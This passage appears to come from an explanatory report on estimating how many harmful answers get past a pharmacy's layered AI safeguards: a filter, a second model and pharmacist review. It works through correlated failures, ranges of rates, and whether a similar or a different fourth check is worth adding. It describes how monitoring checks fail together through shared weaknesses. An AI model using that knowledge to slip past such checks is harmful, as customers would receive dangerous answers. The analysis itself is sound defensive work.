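- **Range under alternatives:** 0.06% to 1% under that assumption, 0.0125% if the checks are independent, and anything from zero to 5% if we assume nothing about dependence.
- **Changes that require a new assessment:** the pharmacy replaces either model, moves the filter and second model onto the same underlying model, or gives its pharmacists many more answers to read. Seven or more harmful answers reaching customers in three months would also require one.

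The last figure comes from the top of the assumed range, a β of 20%. At that value, the pharmacy should expect about 2.5 harmful answers to get through every three months, with only about a 1% chance of seven or more. If seven or more do get through, the assumption is probably wrong. Fewer than seven known cases would be weak reassurance, because customers may not report every case.

The summary should also give the range. If it gives only 0.0125%, most readers won't know that the figure depends on assuming independence. Giving only the midpoint of the bounds, 2.5%, is no better, because no evidence makes the midpoint more likely than any other value in the range.

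### Deciding with a wide range

A range from one harmful answer every eight years to 50 a year is useless for some decisions. Suppose the pharmacy will launch the system only if at most 12 harmful answers a year are likely to reach customers. The range includes values above and below that limit, so the pharmacy should run the joint test before it decides. If no more than 15 of the 100 answers get past the other two checks, the pharmacy can be about 95% confident that the rate is below the limit.

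But the range is enough to decide whether to add a fourth check of the same kind. Suppose this check also misses 5% of harmful answers and has the same weakness as the first three. The table compares it with a different kind of check that also misses 5%, but whose misses are unrelated to those of the first three.

| β for the existing checks | Harmful answers per year with three checks | With a similar fourth check | With a different fourth check |
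| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 10.06 | 10.00 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 2.5 |

The similar check never prevents more than about 0.12 harmful answers a year. If the checks are independent, the others leave it almost nothing to catch, and if they aren't, it misses the same answers they do. Even if each harmful answer costs the pharmacy $200,000, the similar check is worth at most $24,000 a year, so the pharmacy can turn down one that costs more than that without knowing β.

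The different check is at least as good in every row and far better in most. This supports Dung and Mai's preference for safeguards with unusual weaknesses. The comparison assumes that a shared cause defeats every similar check. If shared causes usually defeat only two of the three, a similar fourth check could be worth more, and the pharmacy would need the results of the joint test to estimate how much more.
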